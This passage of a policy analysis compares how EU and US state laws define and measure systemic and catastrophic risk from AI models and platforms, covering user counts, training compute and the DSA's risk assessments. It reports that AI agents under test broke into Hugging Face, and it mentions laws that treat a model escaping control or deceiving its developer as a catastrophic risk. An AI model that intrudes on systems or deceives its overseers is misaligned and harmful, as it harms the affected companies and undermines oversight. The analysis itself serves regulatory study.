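As a compromise, another part of the appendix lists fundamental rights among five broad types of risk, and the Code requires providers to consider all five when they look for systemic risks beyond the four. Hacker and colleagues still call the omission "a significant gap", because they doubt providers will pay much attention to risks outside the main list. Palumbo notes that the same list contains risks that the AI Act's definition does not mention, and takes this as evidence that the category is open.

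When the Commission began enforcing the duties in August 2026, it described them more broadly, naming threats to fundamental rights alongside the four specified risks, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). This did not change the Code, but a provider that assesses only the four risks may now fall short of its duties.

One practical argument for the shorter list is that each of its four risks is a kind of event or behaviour that a developer can at least try to test for. "Fundamental rights" is a set of interests that many different events can damage, so adding the phrase to the list would not give a developer a test to run. This argument doesn't rule out adding large-scale discrimination, because a developer can test for it by giving a model thousands of job applications that differ only in the applicant's name and comparing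 the results.

### Catastrophic risk in US state law

California's Senate Bill 53 defines "catastrophic risk" by numerical thresholds for the casualties or damage from a single incident (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The first version of New York's law, the *Responsible AI safety and education act* (New York State Senate, 2025), used the term "critical harm" and different thresholds. The legislature then repealed that text and adopted California's definition in a bill (New York State Senate, 2026) that became law on 27 March 2026 (PolicyRisk, *New York S 8828*, 2026). Illinois followed with a definition that Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls "virtually identical". The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

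| | Catastrophic risk (California, now also New York and Illinois) | Critical harm (New York's repealed text) |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths or serious injuries | More than 50 people | 100 people or more |
| Financial limit | More than $1 billion in damage to property or loss of it | At least $1 billion in damages to rights in money or property |
| Single incident required | Yes | No |
| How the model contributes | Expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft without meaningful human oversight; or escape from its developer's or user's control | Creation or use of such a weapon; or conduct without meaningful human intervention that would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence |
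| Main exclusions | Information publicly available from a source other than an AI model of this kind; lawful federal activity; harm to which the model did not materially contribute | Harm by another person, unless the developer's activities were a substantial factor and the harm was foreseeable and preventable |

New York's current text cuts the casualty threshold by about half, but it is narrower in how it treats financial losses. Suppose a model, acting without supervision, steals $1 million from each of 1,000 companies over a year. The $1 billion total would have met the threshold in the first text. The current text requires losses of more than $1 billion from a single incident, so the total falls just short, and the thefts may not count as one incident.

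The numbers in the definition of catastrophic risk cover only the size of the harm. The risk must also be "foreseeable and material", and the definition gives no figure for either word. An assessor who puts the chance of an incident with 60 deaths at 1 in 10,000 per year still has to decide whether that is material. The laws largely leave this decision to the companies. Each large developer of frontier models has to publish a framework describing the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous capabilities, so two developers can use different thresholds and both comply.

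California's exclusion of publicly available information and the level reading in the EU both set a baseline, but they set different ones. Suppose older AI models already give out dangerous instructions that are available nowhere else, and a new model gives out the same instructions. On the level reading, the new model adds nothing, so the risk isn't systemic. California's exclusion doesn't apply, because the only other sources are AI models. An assessor could therefore need to report different results under the two baselines, even with a perfect measurement of the danger.

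### The case for a broader definition

Hacker and colleagues want a definition that depends on how harm spreads through society rather than on how advanced a model is. They combine the four criteria described earlier (scale, collective harm, irreversibility and complexity) with four levels at which a systemic risk can arise:

- a single model that many organisations depend on, so that one fault reaches all of them;
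- several models that fail together, for example because their developers used similar data;
- a model built into a large platform, which spreads the model's output;
- a model built into an institution, such as police software that uses biased records to decide where to send officers.

The paper's main objection to the AI Act is that it treats only the most advanced models as posing systemic risk. Less advanced image models have already made it easy to create fake nude pictures of real people, and banks have had recurring failures with old AI systems. This restriction also creates what the paper calls a "moving target problem". A model may no longer count as one of the most advanced once a competitor releases a better one, even if just as many people use it for the same purposes. When progress slows and many models perform about equally well, it becomes unclear which are the most advanced.

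Hacker and colleagues also object to the condition about the Union market. If the phrase refers only to commerce, an assessor would have to express harm to human dignity or to an election as an economic effect. They prefer to read "market" as including the rights that EU law builds into it, and propose deleting the condition in a future revision. Palumbo thinks the condition may make no practical difference, because both EU laws rest on the same treaty article, which concerns the internal market, and courts should interpret both with that aim in mind. Hacker and colleagues find the condition surprising because the DSA's drafters relied on the same article and did not need such a condition.

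The broader framework has its own weakness as a basis for measurement, because its criteria have no numerical limits. Hacker and colleagues apply it to discrimination, hallucinations and environmental damage, and conclude that all three are systemic risks. They exclude isolated cases, such as that of a Norwegian man whom ChatGPT falsely connected with child murder, but their criteria do not specify how many such cases would amount to a systemic risk. Two competent assessors could therefore agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether the criteria apply.

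### The case for a narrower law

Legislators may have good reasons for covering fewer models than could cause systemic harm. Hacker and colleagues accept that a narrow law can spare small companies the cost of compliance, set a clear boundary, and let regulators concentrate on the most likely sources of trouble. But they object that the AI Act writes these limits into the definition of systemic risk instead of putting them in a separate rule about which models it covers.

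California's legislature states in its findings that the law is meant to track the frontier without burdening smaller companies behind it. The legislature also acknowledges that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that new legislation may then be necessary.

There is also a good argument for measuring only the increase in risk. If anyone can already download an older model that gives the same dangerous help, restrictions on a new model will not prevent much harm. By delaying a release or adding safeguards, a developer can affect only the increase. Regulators also have the least experience with the most advanced models, so a duty to investigate may produce the most information there.

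This argument fits weapons better than discrimination. A biased model harms the people it is used to judge whether or not an equally biased model already exists, and fixing it would help them. The narrower definition therefore works best if other laws deal with the harms it leaves out. The DSA covers some of them, and the AI Act has separate rules for "high-risk" uses such as hiring. But Help Net Security reports that the EU has postponed those rules to December 2027 at the earliest, and Hacker and colleagues note that many ordinary chatbot uses are not on the high-risk list.

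### Four hard cases

The table applies each definition to the same four cases. The answers are interpretations of the texts, not court rulings. The AI Act column uses the level reading.

| Case | DSA | AI Act | US state laws | Hacker and colleagues' criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination by a widely used older model | Only if a very large platform or search engine uses it | Probably not | No | Yes |
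| Sexualised images made with Grok and spread on X | Yes | Doubtful | No | Yes |
| Intrusion into Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents | No | Probably | Relevant conduct, but probably too little damage | Unclear |
| Many different models failing in the same way | Only one service at a time | Only one model at a time | No | Yes |

New York's repealed definition gives the same answers as the current state laws in all four cases.

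Suppose thousands of employers use an old language model to sort job applications, and it rejects older women too often. The evidence on whether more advanced models are less biased is mixed. Hacker and colleagues cite research in which additional training reduced some explicit biases, and other research in which implicit bias grew with model size. They argue that discrimination nevertheless meets the AI Act's definition of systemic risk, mainly because people use the most advanced models more widely and trust them more. In this case the older model is the one in wide use, so the same argument suggests that the risk does not meet the definition. Under the presence reading the risk could count, but the older model's provider might still have no duty to assess it.

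Grok is the AI model built into the social network X. Manipulated sexually explicit images and possible child sexual abuse material appeared on the platform, and in January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation under the DSA. Hacker and colleagues call the case "a nearly perfect example" of a risk that arises when a company combines a model with a platform. The case falls into several of the DSA's risk groups at once, including illegal content, fundamental rights and the protection of minors.

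The AI Act is harder to apply. Less advanced image models can make similar pictures, so on the level reading someone would have to show that Grok's capabilities made the problem significantly worse. X's size may have increased the harm more than Grok's advantages over other models did. Testing Grok alone could show how often it produces such images when asked, but finding out how many people saw them requires data from X. The state laws do not apply because sexual images are not among the harms they list and because people asked for the pictures.

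A recital of the AI Act provides a partial solution. If a very large platform contains an AI model and complies with its DSA duties, the law presumes that it has met the corresponding AI Act duties too, unless significant risks emerge that the DSA does not cover. Hacker and colleagues think this can work only if the platform assesses the model and how it distributes content together.

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI published its findings in the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

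The DSA does not apply, because the agents were not part of a very large platform's service. The AI Act fits much better, because cyber offence and loss of control are both on the Code's list and the provider's duty covers risks that arise during development as well as after release. It is less clear whether the risk can spread "across the value chain". A break-in at a company that supplies models to many developers could have that effect, depending on what the intruders reach and change. Under the category reading, the risk would not count as systemic, because older models can also help with cyberattacks.

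The state laws list unsupervised cyberattacks among the relevant kinds of conduct. The intrusion itself does not meet the harm threshold unless it caused more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. It could still be evidence of a catastrophic risk, because the definition concerns what a model may do in future. However, developers might not have to report such an event. California's definition of a "critical safety incident" requires death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. New York's repealed text was broader because it included a model acting on its own "other than at the request of a user", if the event gave evidence of an increased risk of critical harm.

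Hacker and colleagues' framework includes coordinated failures by many agents, so the intrusion may fit one of their four levels. It is harder to judge whether the intrusion meets their criteria, because the direct victim was one company and the damage may have been reversible.

**Many models failing together.** Imagine five hiring models from five developers, each of which wrongly rejects 10% of qualified applicants. A million qualified people each apply to five employers, and each employer uses a different model. If the models make their mistakes independently, the chance that all five reject the same qualified person is

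$$0.1^5 = \frac{1}{100{,}000},$$

so about 10 people are shut out everywhere. If the developers trained the models on such similar data that all five make exactly the same mistakes, 100,000 people are shut out.

This is close to the "common shock" that Kaufman and Scott described in banking. Hacker and colleagues' framework covers it, but the DSA and the AI Act require each company to assess its own service or model. In this example, all five developers would correctly report an error rate of 10% whether 10 people were shut out or 100,000. To tell the difference, someone would have to compare the five models' decisions on the same applicants.

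## Users, dependants and training compute as proxies

Regulators have to decide which companies to supervise before anyone has measured the systemic risk those companies pose, because measuring it is one of the duties that come with supervision. EU law therefore uses easily observed quantities as proxies for that risk. The DSA uses a platform's number of users, and the AI Act uses the number of arithmetic operations performed to train a model. A third law, which covers firms that supply technology to banks and insurers, mainly uses the number and importance of the financial firms that depend on a supplier.

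### The 45 million threshold

The European Commission designates a platform as very large if it has at least 45 million monthly "active recipients" in the EU, averaged over six months. The threshold represents 10% of the EU's population, according to a recital of the DSA. By December 2025 there were 22 designated platforms and 2 search engines, according to the Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026). The Commission added WhatsApp in January 2026.

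A user count measures only exposure, so it can single out the less dangerous of two services. Suppose a marketplace with 50 million users sells a dangerous charger to one user in 100,000 each month, and a marketplace with 1 million users sells one to one user in 1,000. The large marketplace sells 500 dangerous chargers a month and the small one sells 1,000, but only the large one has to assess its systemic risks.

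Amazon raised a version of this objection when it challenged its designation. It argued that illegal products are more likely to turn up on small marketplaces, because large ones have a reputation to protect, and that dangerous products do not spread faster on a large platform. The General Court replied in *Amazon EU Sàrl v European Commission* (2025) that Amazon had offered no evidence for its claim about spread, and that a high user count in any case increases the number of people who can obtain a dangerous product. This is the best argument for counting users, because the same fault harms more people on a larger platform.

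Amazon also argued that marketplaces cannot pose systemic risks because, unlike banks, they do not form a system through which trouble can spread. The court rejected this too, holding that the DSA concerns risks to society as a whole that could affect a significant part of the EU's population, whether or not the platforms are connected. Stanescu (2026), in *Amazon, systemic risk, and the Digital Services Act*, concludes that systemic risk under the DSA does not require interconnectedness in the financial sense, and that reach and scale matter most. He still finds the comparison with banking useful for understanding how the law works, since both regimes pick out the largest firms and impose preventive duties on them. But on his reading a regulator does not have to show that one platform's failure would affect another, so the user count does not have to be a proxy for connections between platforms.

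The Commission had considered using "qualitative" criteria instead, such as a platform's effect on society and the economy, but decided that judging each case separately would make designation slower, costlier and less predictable. Amazon did not dispute that it would have been slower and costlier. The court accepted the Commission's reasoning. It found the distinction by number of users neither arbitrary nor manifestly inappropriate, according to *DSA* (2025), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union. This test is lenient because EU courts give legislators wide discretion over complex choices. The judgment establishes that the threshold is lawful, but it is not evidence that risks become systemic at 45 million users. Amazon told Euronews (2025) that it would appeal, arguing that its store "only sells goods" and does not spread opinions.

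### Counting active recipients

The DSA applies a precise threshold to an imprecise count of users. Under its recitals, a person counts as an active recipient after engaging with the service at least once in the period, even by only looking at what it displays, and does not need to register or buy anything. Where they can, companies should count someone who uses both a phone and a laptop only once, and they may leave out bots, but they do not have to track individuals to do so. The law lets the Commission set a detailed counting method in a delegated act, a kind of regulation that the European Parliament and the Council can block. The Commission has not done so, as Legal 500's *European General Court Addresses User Calculations Under The Digital Services Act* (2026) points out.

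The choice of method can decide whether a company falls under the law. Zalando, an online fashion shop, sells its own goods alongside those of other sellers, and only the other sellers' offers make it an "online platform" under the DSA. More than 83 million people a month used the site. Zalando claimed about 30 million active recipients, based on the value of the other sellers' sales. According to *The General Court dismisses Zalando's appeal against the designation* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025), Zalando could not tell which visitors had seen other sellers' offers. Some product pages served both Zalando and other sellers, and customers learned who the seller was only after choosing a size. The court therefore let the Commission count all 83 million.

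Technius, which owns the live adult video site Stripchat, reported that the site had about 31 million active recipients. It started from the number of visitors, removed duplicates, and then took off a further 49% for people who left after viewing a single page. The Commission thought the visitor figures already excluded most of these people, so it skipped the last step and arrived at about 62 million. Taking 49% off 62 million leaves about 32 million, so this step explains nearly the whole gap. Legal 500 reports that the General Court allowed the Commission to reject the deduction without working out a better one itself. Technius later recalculated the figure for the same months as about 37 million, which, like its first figure, was below the threshold. The Commission ended Stripchat's designation in 2025.

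Companies also count users differently, which makes their totals hard to compare. The annual fee that designated platforms pay for their supervision must be proportionate to their number of users. When the Commission set the fee, it found that the companies had used different methods and data sources with different degrees of precision, and that some treated their methods as confidential. It therefore estimated every platform's users by a single method, with data from two outside firms, Sensor Tower and Similarweb.

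TikTok and Meta successfully challenged the fees for 2023 over the legal form of the method, not its accuracy. In *TikTok Technology Ltd v European Commission* (2025), the General Court accepted that the Commission had good reason to use a common method. But it held that the Commission should have set out the method in a delegated act, with the scrutiny that involves, instead of attaching it to individual fee decisions. The Commission argued at the hearing that it would then have to keep updating a detailed regulation as estimating techniques changed, but the judges were not persuaded. They also held that "active recipients" must mean the same thing for fees as for designation. According to the European Union's press release on both cases, the fee decisions remain in effect for up to 12 months after the judgments become final, so that the Commission can adopt the method properly.

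Zalando complained to Euronews (2025) that the lack of a common method makes the law's application "incoherent" and "uneven". Brandstätter (2026), in *EU platform user-counting rules create legal uncertainty beyond Big Tech*, reports that smaller services and those that combine several kinds of business face the most doubt. Arguably, the doubt affects few companies, since a social network with 200 million users in the EU is above the threshold on any plausible count. But assessors still lack shared data and a shared procedure, even though users are about the easiest thing to count in this field and the law specifies both what to measure and the unit.

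### The reach of an AI model

Counting the users of an AI model is harder, because many people use models inside products that other companies make. Annex XIII of the AI Act lists criteria the Commission can use to decide whether a model belongs in the systemic-risk category. One is whether the model's reach gives it a high impact on the EU's internal market, which is presumed once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model. Another is the number of registered end-users.

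The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, commissioned a study of how to measure this. In *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) define reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model by giving it inputs to which it responds. This includes someone who types a question into a chatbot, but not someone who reads an article without knowing that a model wrote it. The study excludes such indirect exposure because otherwise almost every internet user would be within reach of every major model.

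Only the companies that make a model available know how many people use it, so the proposal relies on their reports. It has four steps:

1. Every company whose models together have more than a certain number of users has to report. Röttger and colleagues expect a cutoff in the thousands, which would cover hundreds of companies.
2. Each month, these companies report for each model how many registered users sent it more than a set number of requests. Where an interface requires no registration, they count internet addresses instead. They report separately the users who reach the model through an API, the connection by which other software can call on it.
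3. The authority adds up the reports for each model.
4. It compares each total with a second threshold, probably in the millions of users, to decide whether reach contributes to the model's systemic risk.

API access is the main difficulty in counting a model's users. If a travel company builds a chatbot on another firm's model, the model's developer sees one API customer, although 3 million people may use the chatbot. Under the proposal, the travel company also reports its 3 million users, so the total is 3,000,001. The extra one is a double count, and people who use the same model through two products are also counted twice. Röttger and colleagues expect the effect to be negligible, but they have no data to test this.

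They considered two ways to count users without relying on companies and rejected both. Public signs of popularity, such as downloads and web searches, cannot show how many people in the EU used a model in a given month. Surveys fail because most people know that they use ChatGPT but not which model or version answers them.

Röttger and colleagues set no final thresholds, because nobody outside the companies knows how users are spread across models. They suggest collecting reports for several months first, but leave open whether the AI Act allows the Commission to demand them. They also exclude a model's use in critical settings such as hospitals and power grids. Their main concern is bias, because a slight political slant in a chatbot's answers has little effect on one reader but could shift public opinion across millions. They think such risks are "almost certainly materialising right now",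 though less severe than those that come with dangerous capabilities.

Counting direct users makes sense for that kind of harm, but it works badly when a few people use a model to make decisions about many others. If 5,000 recruiters use one model to sort applications from 2 million people, the count is 5,000. Users are also counted separately for each model, so a company that spreads 12 million users over four versions could report four models with 3 million users each. Even a very large total might not be enough on its own, if Hacker and colleagues are right that the Act covers only risks that are significantly higher in the most advanced models.

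### Counting the firms that depend on a supplier

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (2022), or DORA, has applied to the EU's financial sector since January 2025. It lets the European Supervisory Authorities, the EU's agencies for banking, insurance and securities markets, designate suppliers of information technology as critical. Article 31 lists four criteria:

- how badly a large failure of the supplier would disrupt financial services, given the number of financial firms it serves and the total value of their assets;
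- how important those firms are, including how many systemically important institutions rely on the supplier and how closely these are tied to other financial firms;
- whether the firms rely on the supplier for critical or important functions, directly or through subcontractors;
- how hard it would be to replace the supplier, or to move data and work elsewhere.

This is the closest technology law comes to the Basel score, and like that score, it leaves out how likely a failure is. Its second criterion avoids the main weakness of a plain count, which would rank a supplier with 2,000 small insurance brokers as customers above one with 40 major banks, even though the banks' supplier can matter more.

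The method works because financial firms have to keep registers of their contracts with technology suppliers, which national supervisors pass to the European authorities. The authorities look first at quantitative indicators, then more closely at the suppliers that stand out. On 18 November 2025 they designated 19 suppliers, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, the software companies SAP and Oracle, the data provider Bloomberg, the telecoms companies Deutsche Telekom and Orange, and consultancies such as Accenture and Capgemini.

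DORA's weakness is that it treats a supplier as critical only if financial firms depend on it, even if every hospital and airport in Europe relies on that supplier. No comparable set of registers shows which companies and public services rely on which AI model.

### What the CrowdStrike failure does to a user count

On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike, an American cybersecurity company, sent a faulty update to its Falcon software, which runs deep inside the Windows operating system to detect attacks. Computers that received the update crashed and could not restart normally. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many machines by hand. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, hospitals postponed appointments, and banks and broadcasters lost services.

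Microsoft estimated that the fault had hit 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Even if each device had belonged to a different person in the EU, the total would have been only 19% of the DSA's threshold. The DSA would not cover Falcon anyway, because it isn't an online platform, but the comparison shows how little of this kind of risk a user count measures. The passengers who slept in airports had never used Falcon, so neither a count of users nor the count of direct interactions that Röttger and colleagues propose for AI models would have included them.

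A count of dependants would have been a better measure, because many of CrowdStrike's customers were organisations that many other people relied on. Under DORA, only the financial firms among those customers would have counted. CrowdStrike is not among the 19 suppliers designated in 2025, which may be correct for a law about finance, since banks can buy similar protection from its competitors.

But no count of dependants would have captured the speed of the failure. CrowdStrike sent the update to its customers' machines at almost the same time. If it had tried the update on 1% of the affected machines first, it might have found the fault after 85,000 crashes instead of 8.5 million, with the same customers. The company's release method mattered about as much as the number of organisations that depended on it.

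### Training compute

Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing this threshold or of learning that it will. The duties for models with systemic risk apply unless the provider convinces the Commission that its model is an exception.

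The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold, but it must consider the seven criteria in Annex XIII. Apart from the two on reach, these are the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), the size or quality of the training data, the computation used for training, the model's kinds of input and output, and the results of capability tests. The annex gives no weights for combining them.

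Anyone who knows a model's size and the amount of text it was trained on can estimate the operations for its main training run:

$$C \approx 6 \times N \times D,$$

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes. For each token, each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes its prediction, one multiplication and one addition, and in about four more when the training software works out how to correct the parameters.

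Meta's Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, came in several sizes. The largest has 405 billion parameters and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

$$6 \times (405 \times 10^{9}) \times (15.6 \times 10^{12}) \approx 3.8 \times 10^{25}.$$

This is nearly four times the threshold. A version with 70 billion parameters, trained on about 15 trillion tokens, comes to

$$6 \times (70 \times 10^{9}) \times (15 \times 10^{12}) = 6.3 \times 10^{24},$$

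or 63% of it.

Training compute can also be estimated from the hardware, by multiplying the hours the chips ran by their top speed and by the share of that speed they achieved. Meta reported 7.0 million chip-hours for the smaller model. The chips can perform about 989 trillion operations a second, and if they achieved 40% of that, the total is 1.0 × 10^25 operations, almost exactly the threshold. The 40% is an assumption, and the reported hours may include work that the formula leaves out. Still, two reasonable methods differ by more than half, and near the threshold the choice between them could decide whether a provider has to notify.

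The formula's result can be off by much more if the assessor uses the wrong parameter count. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model of December 2024, has 671 billion parameters, but each token passes through only 37 billion of them. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The correct count is 37 billion, which gives 3.3 × 10^24, a third of the threshold. Using all 671 billion would give 6.0 × 10^25, six times the threshold.

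### How newer training methods weaken the link with capability

When legislators wrote the AI Act, training larger models on more text generally produced more capable models, and the threshold rests on that pattern. Several techniques now let developers improve a model's abilities without a matching increase in training compute.

*Reinforcement learning* comes after the main training run. The model attempts problems, a program checks its answers, and the training software strengthens whatever led to correct ones. DeepSeek applied this to V3 in January 2025, and its score on a difficult American mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. By DeepSeek's figures, this stage took about 4% as many chip-hours as the earlier training. The law counts these operations too, but they barely changed the model's total, while its score more than quadrupled. The gain would probably be smaller in fields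 where a program cannot easily check the answers.

*Distillation* trains a small model on the answers of a larger one. A 32-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek trained this way scored 72.6% on the same contest. When DeepSeek instead applied reinforcement learning directly to the same small model, it scored 47.0%. Under the AI Act's recitals, training compute includes the computation used to generate training data. But much of the small model's skill comes from the computation that trained the larger one, and an estimate that leaves this out will make the small model look less capable than it is.

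*More computation at use* happens after training, so the threshold does not count it. When DeepSeek had its model answer each contest question 64 times and took the most common answer, the score rose from 71.0% to 86.7% without any change to the model. A user with a larger budget can therefore get better results from a model than the developer's tests may have shown.

Better training methods also change the level of ability that a fixed threshold corresponds to. If the computation needed for the same result halved each year, a model that took 4 × 10^25 operations to train in one year would take 10^25 two years later and 5 × 10^24 the year after that. It would then be below the threshold but just as capable.

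Hacker and colleagues also argue that the compute threshold could miss dangerous models even if compute predicted capability perfectly. A small model embedded in critical infrastructure may endanger society more than a huge one that few organisations have adopted, but only the huge model would meet the threshold.

The threshold's defenders, among them the AI governance researchers Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, accept many of its limits but see it as a first filter, to be followed by tests of capability. A developer can predict the number of operations before training begins, when there is no model to test. Operations are also fairly easy to estimate, and because performing 10^25 of them is very expensive, the threshold excludes universities and small companies. These are good reasons to start with compute, but they do not show that 10^25 is the right threshold.

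The Act allows the Commission to change the threshold by delegated act as technology develops. When Hacker and colleagues published their paper in June 2026, it was still 10^25, though they describe it as under scrutiny for revision. Changing the threshold would not solve the underlying problem. Raising it would exempt older models that nobody still considers advanced, but also more small, capable models, while lowering it would cover DeepSeek-V3 along with many models that pose little danger.

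### Choosing whom to examine and judging how much risk they pose

A proxy can be good at selecting services for closer examination and still be a poor measure of the risk they pose. If 20 of 1,000 services pose a systemic risk, and a size threshold selects 50 services that include 18 of those 20, the threshold works well as a filter. The regulator has 95% fewer services to examine and misses only two that pose a systemic risk. But the other 32 selected services pose no systemic risk, and they may include the largest. A regulator who examined the 50 from largest to smallest could therefore spend years on the wrong ones.

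The distance of a platform or model from a threshold is therefore a weaker measure of its risk than it appears. A platform with 90 million users does not pose twice the risk of one with 45 million, and Llama's 3.8 × 10^25 operations do not make it almost four times as dangerous as a model at the threshold. Exact user numbers are a reasonable basis for the supervisory fee, because the fee is a way to divide the cost of supervision, not a measure of harm.

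Any filter makes mistakes, so it matters whether companies and regulators can correct them. The three laws differ a good deal in this.

| Proxy | Can a company escape by showing that it poses little risk? | Can authorities add one that the proxy misses? |
|---|---|---|
| Users (DSA) | No, it can only dispute the count | No |
| Dependants (DORA) | It can submit its reasons before the authorities decide | There is no single cutoff, and a supplier can ask for designation |
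| Training compute (AI Act) | Yes, in exceptional cases | Yes, under Annex XIII |

The DSA's rule is the simplest to apply but the hardest to correct when it misclassifies a service. Amazon proposed a threshold that companies could rebut, as in the EU's law on digital competition, but the General Court found that the legislators did not have to adopt one. The Commission also cannot extend the rule to a service below the threshold, which may matter more. If people used a forum with 2 million members to organise violence across several countries, the forum would still have to obey the DSA's general rules on illegal content, but the Commission could not make it assess its systemic risks, however strong the evidence.

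## What platforms' risk assessments under the Digital Services Act have shown

The systemic-risk assessments under the DSA are the longest-running in technology, and some companies have now assessed their own services three times. Their published reports describe procedures at length but contain few figures that outsiders could use to check the results.

### The yearly cycle

The company that runs a designated service must identify and assess the risks that come from the service's design, functioning and use every year, and before it launches a feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. Article 35 then requires it to reduce the risks with measures that are "reasonable, proportionate and effective". An independent auditor, paid by the company, examines whether it has met its duties. The company sends the assessment, the list of measures and the audit to the Commission and the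 regulator in the country where it is established, and publishes them.

The European Board for Digital Services, where national regulators work together, uses these documents in its annual overview of the main risks. The Commission can ask a company for more information, open an investigation, and impose a fine of up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

The companies made their first assessments in 2023 but published nothing until late 2024. Reviewers who write about the "second round" may therefore mean the reports published in late 2025, which were the third round for many companies. Bernard (2025), in *Platforms Report to EU Regulators Under DSA*, calls the reports rare documents in which technology companies publicly confront the risks they may pose to society.

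### How X scores a risk

In its third assessment, X (2025) divides the DSA's four groups of risks into 13 separate assessments and takes each through the same steps:

1. It rates the *inherent risk*, meaning the risk if X had no safeguards. This depends on probability and severity. Severity depends on scope (how grave the harm is, especially for vulnerable groups), scale (how far the content reaches users in the EU) and remediability (whether the harm can be undone).
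2. It rates the strength of its controls, such as its rules, moderators and safety features.
3. It multiplies the inherent risk score by the control score to get the *residual risk*, the risk that remains after safeguards.
4. It puts critical and high residual risks in Tier 1, medium ones in Tier 2, and low or negligible ones in Tier 3, and uses the tiers to decide what to work on next.

Two of the 13 assessments show how this works.

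| Step | Public health and well-being | Gender-based violence |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | Possible | Likely |
| Scope | Very high | Very high |
| Scale | High | Low to moderate |
| Remediability | Possibly remediable | From possibly remediable to not remediable |
| Severity | High | High |
| Inherent risk | Medium | High |
| Control strength | Defined | Defined |
| Residual risk | Low (Tier 3) | Medium (Tier 2) |

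Severity and control strength have the same ratings in both columns, so the results differ only because of probability. For public health, X looked at how often it had acted against abuse, self-harm content and sensitive media. It found no clear evidence that some of this content affected public health and concluded that "the full effects remain unknown", so it rated the probability as "possible". The lack of evidence therefore helped to produce a low rating.

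X inferred from its enforcement figures that many of the posts it had acted against probably involved gender-based violence. But enforcement figures also depend on how hard a company looks for violations. If X hired twice as many moderators, it might act against many more posts even if users were no more abusive. X also uses reports from users as an indicator, which it acknowledges is imperfect because people may report some kinds of content more often than others.

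The control rating has a similar problem. X calls its controls "defined" when they are documented, repeatable and well understood, which describes how well it has organised the work but not what share of harmful posts the controls stop. X noted, for instance, that it had no proactive enforcement against nude images shared without consent, yet it gave its controls for gender-based violence the same rating as those for public health.

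A few months after X completed the report, sexualised images made with Grok spread on the platform. X had rated the risk of gender-based violence "medium" without defining that rating by a number of victims or a frequency, so strictly speaking, neither this nor any other event could prove the rating wrong.

The ratings are also hard to compare over time. X reported that its residual risk to democratic processes, elections and civic discourse had improved since 2024, and that no other residual risk had changed. It attributed the improvement partly to better controls and partly to "a more refined evaluation of the risks". Readers cannot tell how much came from each.

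### The same risk on different scales

Meta's method has the same outline but more parts. According to Tech Policy Press' *Reading the Systemic Risk Assessments for Major Speech Platforms*, Meta's assessment for Facebook divides the DSA's list into seven systemic risks and adds an eighth for deceptive and misleading content. Meta then names 19 "problem areas", most of them based on its own content rules, and scores 122 individual risks within them, before and after counting its current controls. Google (2025) also assesses inherent risk, meaning the risk before controls, but follows it with a step called "assessing preparedness".

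The methods differ in more than the number of parts. Watolla (2026), in *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures*, compared those that social media companies used in their 2024 reports. Google had no numerical scale for severity, Snapchat had three levels, Pinterest four, and LinkedIn, Meta, TikTok and X five. X and Google considered whether a harm could be undone, as the DSA's recitals suggest. Meta and TikTok looked instead at the type of harm and who suffers it. Companies can also use the same word to mean different things. TikTok uses "scope" for the number of people affected in the EU, which is close to what X calls "scale".

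Watolla then compared the ratings for illegal content:

| Service | Risk | Before controls | After controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinterest | Illegal content | Medium | Low |
| Facebook | Child sexual abuse material | Tier 5 | Tier 2 |
| Facebook | Hate speech | Tier 4 | Tier 2 |
| Facebook | Infringement of intellectual property | Tier 2 | Tier 2 |
| Instagram | Child sexual abuse material | Tier 4 | Tier 2 |
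| Instagram | Hate speech | Tier 4 | Tier 2 |
| Instagram | Infringement of intellectual property | Tier 2 | Tier 1 |

There is no way to convert Pinterest's "low" rating into one of Meta's tiers. X also uses tiers, but its Tier 1 contains the most serious risks, while Meta's contains the mildest. Meta scores Facebook and Instagram on the same scale, so their ratings can be compared. Instagram's risk from child sexual abuse material is one tier lower than Facebook's before controls are considered, but the tiers alone cannot show whether Instagram has fewer offenders or detects fewer of them.

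Platforms' risk ratings are not comparable even when they use the same words. In a report on its work against disinformation, LinkedIn rates its residual risks for civic discourse, public health and public security as "Low". X gives its residual risk for public health the same rating. LinkedIn is a professional network, while X has more than 94 million monthly users in the EU and describes itself as a digital town square. Both ratings may be right on the companies' own scales, but a regulator cannot use them to judge which service poses the greater risk.

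### What multiplying scores does to a risk

Many organisations score a risk by multiplying a number for severity by a number for likelihood. X combines those two in a matrix, then multiplies when it applies the control score. Multiplication is only valid if the numbers measure amounts, and scores like these usually only rank risks, so a severity score of 4 does not necessarily mean twice as much harm as a score of 2.

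Suppose each level stands for a tenfold change. Severity 2 means 100 people harmed, severity 4 means 10,000 and severity 5 means 100,000. Likelihood 1 means a 1 in 1,000 chance each year, likelihood 2 means 1 in 100 and likelihood 3 means 1 in 10.

| Risk | Severity | Likelihood | Score | Expected number harmed per year |
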